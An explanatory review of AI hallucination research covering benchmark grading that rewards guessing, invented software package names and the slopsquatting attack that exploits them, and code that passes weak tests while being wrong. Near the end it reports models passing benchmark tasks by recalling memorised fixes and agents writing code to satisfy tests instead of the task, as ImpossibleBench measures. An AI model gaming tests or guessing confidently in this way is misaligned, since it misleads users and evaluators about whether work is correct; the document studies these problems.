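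If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the confidence threshold for answering.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if more than | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score for a random birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
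| 0 | 0% sure | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% sure | 0.2 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −0.6 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −3.0 | −8.97 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score it lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution accordingly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call this an open rubric in the revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

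They illustrate the problem with two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is the better model by accuracy. With an instruction in the question to make their best guess, however, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it abstained more, not because it knew less.

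Kalai and colleagues then tested a simple safeguard on four larger models. The model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. This cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when one point was deducted for each error. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard. Under open rubrics, it helped all four models at every penalty. But at zero penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that gain isn't evidence that caution helps. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, and would have done better by never answering.

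The experiment shows which methods a grading scheme favours, but not that a developer who switched to open rubrics would produce a model that hallucinates less, because Kalai and colleagues did not train any models this way.

### Errors that are not about arbitrary facts

The inequality applies to any kind of error because it doesn't depend on why a model misclassifies statements. Kalai and colleagues discuss several reasons for misclassification besides missing facts.

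A model may be too weak for the task. Language models of the 1980s often predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Kalai and colleagues explain the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK similarly. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word and correctly counts one D.

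Other problems need more computation than any model can do. A model asked to decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key can only guess or abstain. Models also make mistakes on questions unlike those in their training data, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. Finally, they repeat falsehoods from the training text. The theorems of Kalai and colleagues do not cover this last cause, because they assume that the training text contains no falsehoods.

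These causes need different remedies. A search engine can supply a missing birthday but, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, may not help a model count letters. Written reasoning fixes the letter count but can't produce a birthday that the model never learned. More accurate training text would help with conspiracy theories but not with encryption. The first argument shows how errors in judging statements turn into errors in generating them, but it does not trace the errors in judgement to a single cause.

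The grading argument is a better candidate for a common cause, because the benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining cover code and mathematics as well as facts. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software, abstaining scores zero, the same as a patch that fails the tests. But this explains only why a model answers when it is unsure. A model that is 95% sure that the jacket cost $96 should still answer, even if a mistake loses nine points. The open-rubric experiments also used only factual questions, so they don't show whether a stated penalty would reduce errors in code or mathematics.

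### Objections and replies

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, yet few published papers should appear only once in training text, because authors, journals and libraries all list them. The singleton bound therefore predicts few such errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the bound is only a minimum, so models can make more errors than it predicts, and that the model may store titles poorly. The theorem still holds, but in that case the singleton rate does not explain invented references.

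Another objection is about truth. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the training source. If a model's training text came from Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, even a true one. The 2025 theory is more flexible, because V can include true statements that are absent from the source. But it takes the division into V and E as given, so it can't settle whether a faulty inference is a hallucination.

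Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim, made by some researchers, that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know". Such a system would answer too few questions to be much use as a general assistant. Kalai and colleagues also cite work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, among others, on a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output.

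Kalai and colleagues argue that even with better models and web search, accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find. When a search fails, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess, so the problem remains. They concede that their own proposal has a practical weakness, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering.

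### How factual tests establish the right answer

Measuring any of this requires reliable answer keys, and obscure facts are hard to check. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions. One person wrote a question with a single answer that should not change over time, and a second person answered it independently. The question was kept only if the two answers matched and at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong.

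To estimate the errors remaining in the benchmark, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The grader was mistaken about 15 of these, and the person had made mistakes on another 13. The other 28 were due to faults in the benchmark, hence the estimate of about 3%. One question was about the distance between two cities but didn't specify whether by road or by air. For another, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

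SimpleQA records abstentions, but its main score, an F-score, still rewards some guessing. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Under this formula, a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model scoring 40% therefore gains by answering when its chance of being right is just over 20%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a loophole of this kind and suggest penalizing wrong answers as an alternative.

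Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions. They found 119 similar questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. When they compared sources for 1,218 of the remaining questions, they dropped 145 (12%, far more than 3%), mostly because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. One likely reason for the high rate is that they had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong, which would include questions where the answer key was faulty.

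They also replaced many exact numbers with ranges. The original key gave 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019, so a model that answered 8,333 was marked wrong. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4.

Google's FACTS Parametric test starts from questions that many people ask. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, had a model with search propose each answer, and kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong without search. Three people then checked each answer on the web and rejected disputed ones. The facts had to be permanent or tied to a date, and a Wikipedia page had to support each one. Since developers almost certainly train their models on Wikipedia, a wrong answer usually means the model failed to retain or retrieve a fact in its training text. The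 singleton bound instead concerns facts missing from that text.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) relies more on automation. An AI agent wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative and recent sources, with human review, and revised or removed ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so it became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Some questions are about software, such as which error JavaScript gives for a particular operation. These answers can change with a new release, so questions include the version number where it matters.

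### Scores with and without search

AA-Omniscience applies the penalty idea. Models are told to answer only if they are confident, and the main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers.

At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 81%, despite the instruction to abstain. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best main score, at just 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model which never answered would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36.

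Scores have since risen quickly. GPT-6 Astra reached 44 on the original questions, according to Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and abstains or partially answers on about 9%. Even the leading model therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right.

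Other models guess much less often. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. A model can achieve a low rate by abstaining, even if it can answer few questions correctly, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

Some headline grading has also begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of the company's overall index to accuracy on this test and another 5% to avoiding hallucination. Under that weighting, a model that gets half the questions right and abstains on the rest would raise its index score by guessing on one more only if it were more than 50% sure of the answer.

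Haas and colleagues found that models with search score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so they recommend using it only to test recall. FACTS has a separate search test with harder questions, many of which require combining several facts. The table shows results that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones listed.

| Model | Correct without search | Declined without search | Correct with search | Declined with search |
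|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 16.9% |

The two tests use different questions, so the gap between the columns does not directly measure the benefit of search. Still, the models' results are much closer together when they can look things up, as one would expect if they differ mainly in what they remember. Even with search, all three models answered between about 10% and 13% of the questions incorrectly when they could have declined.

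## Invented software packages: false facts inside code

A computer program also relies on facts about the world, such as which packages exist. A package is code published for others to use, for example to read PDF files. Public registries such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript, and crates.io for Rust, where packages are called crates, store each package under a unique name. Programmers download packages with a package manager. For example, the command `pip install` followed by a package's name downloads that package from PyPI.

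A model that cannot consult the package registry has to recall a package's name from its weights. If it recalls no suitable name, it can still write a plausible one. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a JavaScript program for monitoring an application. The program loads the real package `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node` and the nonexistent `@opentelemetry/auto`.

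Installing an invented package normally fails, and the programmer notices. But anyone can upload a package to PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the package names it invents and publish malicious code under those names. Anyone who later gets the same suggestion and installs the package runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

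In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (January 2026), Eriksen describes registering an invented package name, `react-codeshift`, on npm after it had already spread widely. Nobody had published a package of that name, yet 237 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub contained instructions for AI coding agents to install it. Aikido, the security company that published the research, traces the name to a batch of 47 instruction files that a model wrote for such agents and other people copied. The name blends two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Eriksen's empty package kept getting a couple of downloads a day, apparently from agents following the instructions.

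References to nonexistent packages do not always come from models. Eriksen, in *npx Confusion*, recalls that the documentation for MikroORM, a database tool, included a command to run a package that didn't exist. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports that attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages under plausible names within 48 hours. Such names can deceive people as well as models, so their use does not show that a model invented them.

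### Rates in 2024 and 2026

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. About half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. A model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages.

The researchers collected any install commands in each sample to find out which packages it needed. They also showed the model its own code and asked which packages the code required, and separately asked which packages would help with the original task. They then compared every name with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024.

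Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) were not on the lists. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of these were each produced by only one model.

Spracklen and colleagues then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same false name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Some names are therefore predictable enough for an attacker to exploit. In the birthday example, by contrast, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts. A programming task may suggest one obvious name, whereas one date is about as plausible as another.

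However, some of the repetition may be due to the temperature setting, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. In the main tests, Spracklen and colleagues asked for package names at a temperature of 0.01, where the model almost always picks the most likely token. If they kept this setting for the reruns, many answers would have repeated whether they were right or wrong.

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one such name. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model among them, had a rate of 4.8% and was no longer an outlier. All five models invented 104 names in common, so a single malicious package published under one of these names could reach users of several companies' models.

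Churilov concludes that these models do about as well as the commercial models of 2024. The comparison is approximate, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages. Small models still do much worse. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight open models with at most 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. On average, about 30% of the packages these models recommended did not exist.

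### What a registry lookup can settle

Researchers can quickly check whether a package exists by looking it up in a registry such as PyPI, but they first have to decide which names to look up. Python's standard library, which includes `os`, `math` and `json`, needs no installation, and these names are not on PyPI. Djire and colleagues found that counting them as invented would have raised their average rate of invented packages for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%.

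A package's name in the registry can also differ from the name that programs use to import it. For example, programs load the PDF tool `tabula-py` with `import tabula`, but Schipper (2026) points out in *Slopsquatting* that `pip install tabula` fetches an unrelated formatter for text tables, last updated in 2012. A registry lookup would not catch this mistake, because a package named `tabula` does exist.

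Churilov corrected earlier versions of the study for such reasons. He first counted 1,394 invented mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of these, 189 were correct import names of real packages, 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model named them, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. After these and a few smaller corrections, 1,098 remained.

The date of a registry lookup matters because someone may register an invented name after a model produces it. Churilov therefore compared when a model produced each name with when the package first appeared. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the model produced them, 25 were in a registry about six months later, at least one of them with malware. A lookup at that point would have labelled those 25 names as real. An attacker who registers a hallucinated name can therefore make it pass the check without any change in the model.

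Private packages cause the opposite mistake. A company may use a package that no public registry lists, and a lookup then rejects a name that is correct for that company's programmers.

Even a package that exists and contains no malware may not suit the task. Djire and colleagues compared the models' recommendations with the ten packages whose descriptions best matched each task. On average, only about 15% of the recommended names were among those ten. This is a rough measure, since a suitable package can have an unusual description.

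### Invented crates in Rust

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave 2,794 Rust programming tasks to six models. They compared the crate names in the resulting code with crates.io, the standard library and a list of known alternative names. By their count, 22.23% of 48,494 crate references were hallucinations. The rates ranged from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27% for Claude 4 Opus.

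A false crate name in Rust code usually causes a reliability problem before it causes a security problem. The package manager downloads a crate only if a separate file lists it, so the code alone fails to build.

The results for Rust differ from those for Python. Neither a larger model nor a lower temperature clearly reduced the hallucination rate, and asking models to check and revise their own answers reduced it by only two to three percentage points. The most frequent false crate, with 1,086 mentions, was `thread`, which is a real module in the standard library. Zheng and colleagues attribute about 45% of the hallucinations to this confusion between modules and crates, which they explain as models recalling a real name but putting it in the wrong place.

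A simpler explanation for at least some of these cases is that the names refer to modules or data types rather than crates. A Rust program that declares `use std::thread;` can correctly call `thread::spawn`. Zheng and colleagues extracted crate names from the beginnings of such expressions, but do not describe checking for an earlier declaration. Other supposed crates, such as `httpresponse` and `myenum`, look like lower-case versions of `HttpResponse` and `MyEnum`, which are typical names for data types that programmers often define themselves.

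Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their parser may mistake other names for crates. If it often did, the true rate of invented crates is well below 22%. This would also help explain why model size and temperature seemed to matter so little, since much of the count would be ordinary code. Djire and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models for lists of packages instead of extracting the names from code. They found that the larger model in a family had a rate of invented packages 18 to 20 percentage points lower than the smaller one in all four languages they tested.

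### Delulu: checking by running the code

*DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) verifies invented names by running code. The benchmark has 1,951 examples in seven programming languages, each with a gap in the middle of a real GitHub file. Each false completion contains one of four errors: an invented import, an invented method (a function attached to an object), an invented parameter or an undefined variable. One invented method is `df.remove_nulls()`, which, like `pandas.read_jsonl`, sounds like part of pandas.

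They built the examples as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet changed a single element of the correct code to something plausible but false.
2. Four other models judged the code, and the researchers kept examples that misled them.
3. The researchers ran both versions in a container, an isolated environment with the necessary software installed. The original had to run, and the altered version had to fail with the expected kind of error.
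4. Three human experts reviewed the pairs, rejecting 6 and editing 207.

Running the code catches errors that a registry lookup would miss. For example, `from sklearn.neural import DeepClassifier` refers to a module that doesn't exist in a real package. The result is valid for the 2025 software versions in the container, but a later release could add the missing module.

Erfanian and colleagues first had 11 open models fill the gaps. The best, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wrote code that ran 84.5% of the time. It did worst on the examples for invented imports, at 77.1%, compared with 85% to 91% for the other types. But only about 1% of its completions resembled the false version more than the correct one, so most of its failures were probably other mistakes.

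The detection test gives clearer evidence about types of error. Eight models judged the correct and false versions separately and received credit only if they got both right. Claude 4.5 Opus, the best of them, scored 98.1% on undefined variables and 83.4% on invented imports. Undefined variables were the easiest type for all eight models, and invented imports were the hardest for five, including the two best. A model can find an undefined variable from the file alone, but rejecting an invented import requires knowledge of what the package contains.

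This resembles the difference between computing the price of a jacket and recalling a birthday, although both errors are in code. The scores do not measure how often either error occurs in practice, because a model planted the errors and the researchers selected examples that were hard to judge.

### Do these errors behave like other knowledge errors?

An invented package is a knowledge error when classified by content, because the model is wrong about what exists. If forgotten or missing facts are also the cause, models should make more errors about rare packages. Spracklen and colleagues found some evidence of this. In Python, all 16 models had higher error rates on topics and packages that had become popular within the past year, by about 10% on average. Training text would have contained less about these. But none of these studies counted how often each package appeared in a model's training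 text, so the evidence that rarity matters is indirect.

Models often seem to invent package names by combining or misapplying things they have learned. Among the invented Python names, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) also counts such names as package hallucinations, and classes them all as errors of fact. Only 0.17% of the invented Python names were packages since removed from PyPI, so outdated knowledge explains very few of them. Churilov suggests that the names that all five models invented may come from tutorials that use informal package names, or from naming conventions that the models extend too far. Guessing a name from a convention involves some inference, unlike guessing a birthday. The inference is often reasonable, but the guess is wrong because the registry doesn't follow the convention in that case.

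But missing knowledge does not fully explain these errors. When Spracklen and colleagues asked models whether names they had produced were valid Python packages, three of the four tested answered correctly more than 75% of the time, so they could often reject a name they had just recommended. The prompts may have encouraged the models to invent names, because requests for package lists required the answer to begin with a package name. As with benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, a model that was unsure had to guess.

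False names can also come from the user. When Djire and colleagues put invented packages into their prompts, the share of false recommendations rose by up to 45 percentage points. For Ruby, the share reached 81% to 95%, depending on the defence used. In these cases the models were repeating a false premise, so gaps in recall were not the only cause.

Retrieval is a more direct test, since supplying real package names should help if the model lacks them. The table shows the share of names the researchers counted as invented. The figures from Djire and colleagues are averages over eight models.

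| Study | Language and model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Python, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 12.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Python, CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| Djire and colleagues | Python | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| Djire and colleagues | Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| Djire and colleagues | Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% |
| Djire and colleagues | JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% |
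| Zheng and colleagues | Rust, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 21.9% | 20.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Rust, OpenCoder | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Rust, Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.1% | 20.4% |

When models listed packages, retrieval cut the rate of invented packages by about half or more in four of the five Python, Ruby and Rust results, as one would expect of a knowledge error. In JavaScript, however, retrieval made seven of the eight models worse. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their npm index or its configuration. The weak results of Zheng and colleagues are harder to interpret, because a list of real crates cannot correct a misplaced module name or code that was already right.

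Further training reduced the rate of invented packages even more. Spracklen and colleagues trained two models on package lists from their earlier experiment, after removing the invented names. DeepSeek Coder's rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of programming problems it solved on HumanEval, a standard test, also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama's rate fell from 26.3% to 10.3%, and its HumanEval score from 19.6% to 16.4%. The models may have become worse at writing code because the training answers were lists of packages rather than programs. Since the same training made the models better at naming real packages but worse at writing working programs, these are at least partly separate skills.

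## Code that runs but does the wrong thing

A program can use only real packages and functions and still give the wrong answer. ChatGPT wrote such a program in 2023 for an exercise in HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems. The task was to find the elements that two lists have in common and return them in order, without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, reproduce the solution, which was in essence:

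```python
def common(l1, l2):
    common_elements = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    common_elements.sort()
    return list(set(common_elements))
```

The function finds the shared elements and sorts them. The last line then turns the sorted list into a set and back into a list, apparently to remove duplicates, although none are left by then. A Python set doesn't keep its elements sorted, so this step can undo the sorting.

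HumanEval's own tests did not detect the mistake. The function correctly returns [2, 3] for the inputs [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], but only by luck. The standard version of Python stores a small set in eight slots and normally places each whole number according to its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 0 to 7 therefore come out in ascending order, but 8 has a remainder of 0 and can come out first. When both input lists are [6, 8, 1], the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

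### Syntax, runtime and logic errors

Programmers distinguish three kinds of error. A syntax error, such as a missing bracket, breaks the grammar of the language, so Python can't run the program at all. A runtime error stops a program partway, for example when the program calls a function that doesn't exist. ChatGPT's function has a logic error, because it runs to the end and returns the wrong result.

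Voronkova and colleagues got their figure of about 78% logic errors by running the tests and recording which error Python reported. They counted a failure as a logic error if the program ran but its output failed a test. They tested five models of about 7 billion parameters (StarCoder2, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and Magicoder) on two similar sets of exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. The share of logic errors ranged from 62.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval to 90.6% for Magicoder on MBPP. These are small models and short exercises, so the share may differ for current agents working on large projects.

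The category is also broad. One of the failed programs contains only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. It runs, returns nothing and fails the test, so it would count as a logic error under this method even though it contains no logic.

Another attempt at the same problem is a clearer reasoning error, because the question contained everything the model needed. In the problem, n cars drive from left to right along an endless road while n others drive from right to left, and they pass through each other when they collide. Every car meets all n cars coming the other way, so there are n² collisions. The model's function instead computes two totals of "distances" and subtracts one from the other. Both totals add up the numbers from 1 to n, so the function always returns 0.

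Missing information can lead to similar failures. When Voronkova and colleagues hid half of the tokens in the middle of each HumanEval prompt, CodeLlama's share of correct programs fell from 25.9% to 15.0%, while the share with valid syntax barely changed, from 92.0% to 90.3%. A model given only part of a task can still write syntactically valid code for a different task, so a logic error is not always evidence of bad reasoning.

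### Unit tests and pass@k

Each of HumanEval's 164 problems gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do. The model writes the function, and a set of short checks called unit tests then runs it on chosen inputs. The function counts as correct only if it passes every test.

Since a model can write a different program each time, researchers usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the standard formula:

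pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of programs the model wrote for a problem, c is the number that passed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n all fail. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. There are 252 ways to pick five of the 10 programs, and in 21 of them all five fail, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

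In the tests by Liu, Xia and colleagues, ChatGPT scored 69.4% on HumanEval at pass@1 and 94.0% at pass@100. The pass@100 figure matters to a user only if a test suite or some other check can pick out a correct program from the hundred.

### What extra tests found in HumanEval

Liu, Xia and colleagues suspected that HumanEval had too few tests, with an average of fewer than ten per problem. They built a tool called EvalPlus to add more:

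1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and writes about 30 inputs that might expose mistakes.
2. EvalPlus makes many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
3. It runs the reference solution and the model's program on every input and compares the outputs.

The average number of tests rose to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, an open model that had tied with ChatGPT on the original tests, overtook it on the new ones with 64.6%.

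Most of the extra tests were redundant. A selection averaging 16 tests per problem lowered GPT-4's score almost as far as the full set did, to 78.0%. The most useful selection method was to keep tests that had already exposed errors in other models' programs.

Liu, Xia and colleagues also found defects in 18 (11%) of the human-written reference solutions, ten of which had faulty logic. One function that checks dates rejected 31 December 1999 because a missing pair of brackets made Python apply the 30-day limit to every month, not just to April, June, September and November. No test in HumanEval caught this. In FacTool, a model's faulty reference programs had caused the same problem.

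### Tests that accept wrong fixes

The problems in SWE-bench involve larger programs and come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to that code). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of hidden tests used to check the patch. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, to check that nothing else has broken. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that software engineers reviewed in 2024.

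The projects' developers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so the tests may miss errors in other fixes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The password has to be text, so the developers' fix converts it first. The test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion, although they would fail if a password were stored as a number.

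To find such gaps, Yu, Cao and colleagues first had a model write tests for code that the existing tests never ran. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added new tests to catch them. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the existing tests, and 2,184 of these (about 20%) failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The models could see the developers' fix when they wrote the new tests, so some tests may require details that the task left open. The method includes a step to loosen such tests, but the 20% still depends partly on what the models counted as correct.

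Earlier work had found the same weakness on a smaller scale. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) traced 36.4% of the patches it judged certainly incorrect to faulty extra changes in the program's behaviour. By contrast, *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch that does too little. The patch corrects Django's `escape()` function but omits a change needed in the code that processes web addresses, and it passes because the tests check only the direct output of `escape()`.

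Human reviewers apply a stricter standard than the tests do. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. That adjustment was large, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had adopted. Some rejections were for poor style rather than wrong behaviour, and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so this doesn't mean that half of the patches were incorrect. The newest agent in the study used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025.

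### Tests that reject correct fixes

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests for 35.5% of the tasks required a particular implementation, and those for another 18.8% checked for features that the description never mentioned.

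One task asks the model to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs so that the diagrams show the types of variables. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the developers created for their own fix. The task description doesn't mention this function, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails with an import error. The error message looks much like the one for an invented function, although the model didn't invent one.

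The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the share of flawed tasks to be lower, at 5% to 10%.

### Passing without solving the task

If a test requires something that the task description doesn't mention, a model can still pass by remembering the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django 4.1, which introduced it. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of another task, the model reproduced details of the official fix, including the line numbers. Passing such tasks partly depends on factual recall, even though the benchmark is meant to measure programming.

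An agent may also write code to pass the tests rather than to do the task. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures this by making the tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent that passes the tests cannot have followed the instructions.

These problems make it hard to say exactly how well current agents program, although their scores have risen quickly. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after the best score reached 80.9%, and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's audit *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that frontier models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

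If the estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so at least 10% of all tasks must be both broken and passed. Weak tests could explain many of these passes, and good guesses or memorised fixes could explain others. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's automated review.

### One bug, several categories

Researchers have proposed several ways to classify code hallucinations, and these often put the same bug in different categories. CodeHalu, by Tian and colleagues (2025), sorts them by what happens when the code runs. Voronkova and colleagues list its four main types as mapping, naming, resource and logic hallucinations. *Beyond Functional Correctness*, by Fang Liu and colleagues (2024), sorts them by what the code conflicts with. Its categories include conflict with the user's intent, conflict with knowledge,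 inconsistency, repetition and code that has no effect.

A third scheme, by Lee and colleagues (2025), follows the stages at which code can fail. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) summarises the scheme's four groups as syntax, runtime, functional correctness and code quality. The last group includes security weaknesses and code that is needlessly hard to maintain, so even a program that gives the right output can count as a hallucination.

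The table applies these schemes to the sorting bug and to the invented function `pandas.read_jsonl`. It also includes the definition from *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026), which separates hallucinations from ordinary errors.

| Scheme | Sorting bug | `pandas.read_jsonl` |
|---|---|---|
| CodeHalu | Logic hallucination | Naming hallucination |
| *Beyond Functional Correctness* | Conflict with intent, or with knowledge of how sets work | Conflict with knowledge |
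| Lee and colleagues | Functional correctness hallucination | Runtime hallucination |
| Dasu and colleagues | Error, not a hallucination | Hallucination |

The finished code does not show what caused the sorting bug, so the bug could go in either of two categories in *Beyond Functional Correctness*. The model may have overlooked the request for a sorted list, or it may have wrongly assumed that sets stay sorted.

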